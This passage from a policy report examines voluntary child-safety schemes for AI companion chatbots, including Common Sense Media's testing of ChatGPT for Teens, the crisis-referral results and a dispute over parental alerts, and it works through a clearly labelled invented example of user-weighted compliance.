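AI companies have also met researchers at workshops, including one on companion design that Anthropic held with Stanford. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* describes another, where participants discussed how to define chatbot harms, how to measure them in real use and how measurement could help reduce them. They called for clearer categories and standard measurements. Any scheme would need these before its auditors could test for emotional dependency.

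The guest lists favour large companies. Stanford Medicine's *Spotlight on Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health and Wellbeing* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI, Google and TikTok as attending a similar event. A solo developer is unlikely to be invited. Attending also doesn't commit a company to anything.

### Ratings that no company has to accept

Common Sense Media, the child-advocacy group that sponsored California's chatbot bills, rates AI products without asking their makers to join a scheme. In May 2026 it set up the Youth AI Safety Institute to expand this work. Common Sense Media (2026) compares the institute to organisations that crash-test cars and publish the results. The group also plans to build open-source tests that developers can run themselves, which could save a small firm the cost of designing its own.

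Common Sense Media asks a company for information about its product but rates the product even if the company doesn't reply, according to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Testers pose as teenagers and, where possible, use accounts registered to teenagers. They weigh the severity and likelihood of each harm, then place the product on a scale from "Minimal" to "Unacceptable" risk. A chatbot should detect at least 95 percent of clear disclosures of a crisis. The company sees the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but it can't change the rating.

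The ratings cover a few smaller firms. In April 2025 Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) judged Character.AI, Nomi and Replika unacceptable for anyone under 18. Neither Character.AI nor Nomi had robust age checks in the months eSafety asked about later that year. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits when it barred teenagers from open-ended chat, so there is little sign that the rating alone changed either product.

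The method may also favour small apps. The institute considers how widely a product is used, reasoning that a failure rate tolerable in a niche product could harm many children in a popular one. That makes sense for deciding what to warn parents about first, but an obscure companion app could get a milder rating than ChatGPT for the same conduct, and the institute might not test it.

### ChatGPT for Teens

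The institute's most detailed rating is of a general assistant. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The institute had already tested ChatGPT that summer, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. In Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, the institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it.

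ChatGPT refused every explicit request for sexual or romantic role-play and generally withheld instructions for self-harm. Clinicians judged much of its mental health advice sound, but it was less reliable at referring teenagers to someone who could help. Before testing, three psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

| Response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
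|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop from 77 to 74 percent is about six prompts and could be chance, but both figures are far below the 95 percent threshold. Common Sense Media notes that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen features may not have caused the differences. The testers also used their own prompts, not a sample of what teenagers write. Still, the tests provide a measured compliance rate on crisis response, which companion apps largely lack.

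OpenAI disputes the results, saying that larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to under-18s during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The results and OpenAI's claim could both be true, because the number of resources displayed can rise when more teenagers raise crises or when ChatGPT offers help that nobody needs. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that clinicians thought needed none.

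The sharpest dispute is over parental alerts. The institute's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI called the findings "inaccurate" because accounts need about three hours to finish linking, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, but didn't publish how many of each.

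OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the test but doesn't invalidate it. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after seeing the draft, so parents had no way to know about it before then either. The correction is small, but it is a clear case where a rating led a company to change what it tells its users.

OpenAI is unusually sensitive to such criticism because it is rich and famous, yet it kept the product open to teenagers. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic help fund the institute, and OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure together in January, but these ties do not seem to have softened the rating. A funder could still influence which products the institute tests next, and the makers of small companion apps don't have foundations to fund it.

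Testing 300 companion apps as thoroughly would take about 1.2 million prompts, as well as clinicians' time. Sending only the 201 crisis prompts to each app would produce about 60,000 replies, which a team could score with software and spot checks.

### Who is bound, and by whom

| Scheme | Who writes the rules | Who must join | How breaches come to light | Penalty | Who acts if a firm ignores it |
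|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISR's initiative (proposed) | Companies, psychologists and advocacy groups | Nobody | Undecided | Undecided | Perhaps the FTC, if a member breaks a public promise |
| CARU's risk matrix | CARU and its supporters | Nobody | No checks | None | Nobody, beyond CARU's older guidelines |
| Workshops | Nobody | Nobody | No checks | None | Nobody |
| Common Sense Media ratings | Common Sense Media and its advisers | Nobody, but any product can get a rating | Testers posing as teenagers | Bad publicity | Parents and legislators, if they choose |
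| Licensed verifiers (proposed) | The state sets outcomes, private bodies set tests | Nobody | Tests and monitoring | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection | The state, for the verifier |
| Apple's store rules | Apple | Every developer in the store | Review and complaints | Delisting | Apple |
| Australia's code | Industry, with eSafety's approval | Every company serving Australians | Yearly reports, complaints and inquiries | Up to A$49.5 million after an ignored order | eSafety |

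The American chatbot schemes in the first five rows cannot compel an uninterested small firm to take part. A certification mark for companion apps would have the same limit unless a gatekeeper required it.

Lawsuits might give gatekeepers a reason to act. By May 2026 families and others had filed more than 25 private cases alleging that chatbots harmed people's mental health. Engle and colleagues note that plaintiffs in two of them also sued companies that had supplied computing power or money to the chatbot's operator, and that in one case a court refused to dismiss the claims. If suppliers came to expect such claims, they might ask small customers to prove they had adopted a code. But that ruling doesn't decide who is liable, and suppliers of free models would have little to fear.

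### Counting apps or counting users

Since most users are on a few apps, a voluntary scheme could protect many people even if most firms ignore it. As an invented example, suppose there are 300 companion apps, and the 30 that join a scheme have 90 percent of the users. If tests find that 95 percent of members and 30 percent of outsiders comply, regardless of size, then only about 37 percent of apps comply, but those apps have about 89 percent of the users.

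The number of compliant apps is then 28.5 members plus 81 outsiders, or 109.5 of 300, which is 36.5 percent. But weighted by users, the figure is

(0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.885

so 88.5 percent of users are on a compliant app. The scheme's annual report might quote only the 95 percent for members. All three numbers are correct, and a legislator needs to know which one an industry is quoting.

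The 90 percent assumption is optimistic because it requires nearly all of the most popular apps to join. The share of protected users also depends on which members break the rules, and it could fall sharply if the most popular app were one of them.

If the safeguards annoy some people and a tenth of members' users leave for outside apps, members will have 81 percent of users and outsiders 19 percent. The share of users on a compliant app then falls to about 82.7 percent. That is still high, but the overall figure doesn't show which users left.

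Suppose the market has a million users, and 50,000 of them are at serious risk, such as teenagers who talk to a character about suicide. Member apps start with 90% of all users, including 45,000 of those at risk. If 90,000 users then leave the member apps, they might include half of those 45,000, because age checks and crisis messages interrupt at-risk users most.

| Invented example | On member apps | On a compliant app |
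|---|---|---|
| All users, before anyone leaves | 90% | 88.5% |
| All users, after a tenth of members' users leave | 81% | 82.7% |
| Users at risk, if half of those on member apps leave | 45% | 59.3% |
| Users at risk, if all of those on member apps leave | 0% | 30% |

Whether the scheme has helped at-risk users depends on how members behaved before it. If 60 percent of members already complied, 57 percent of these users were already on a compliant app, so the scheme has raised their protection by only about two points. If slightly more than half of these users leave, they are worse off than without the scheme, even though protection for users overall improves.

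### Do teenagers move?

The Reddit posts after Character.AI's restrictions show that some teenagers wanted to switch apps and that small developers were ready to take them, but not how many switched. Engle gives no data for her claim that children switch apps, so the one-tenth figure in the example is a guess.

A teenager may not have to change apps to avoid teen protections. Common Sense Media's testers opened ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle school, puberty and needing lifts from parents. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but never switched an account to the teen version. OpenAI told Axios that its age estimate can take up to two weeks, so a longer test might have ended differently. A scheme that counted teenagers on adult accounts as users of a compliant app would overstate how many teenagers it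 protected.

There is also no good evidence on whether the most vulnerable users are the most likely to leave. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. Those users may have the strongest reason to look for a replacement when a character changes or disappears, and companion apps are marketed to them. Rauh and colleagues quote one app, Paradot, promising to provide "solace". But people who depend on a particular character might also accept an age check to keep it.

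Where teenagers go after leaving a companion app also matters. A teenager who switches to ChatGPT gets a product that refuses explicit sexual role-play, though it still talks like a friend. One who switches to an app whose age check is a tickbox may get neither protection nor a helpline. A survey could measure both kinds of move by asking the same teenagers which apps and accounts they used before and after a restriction.
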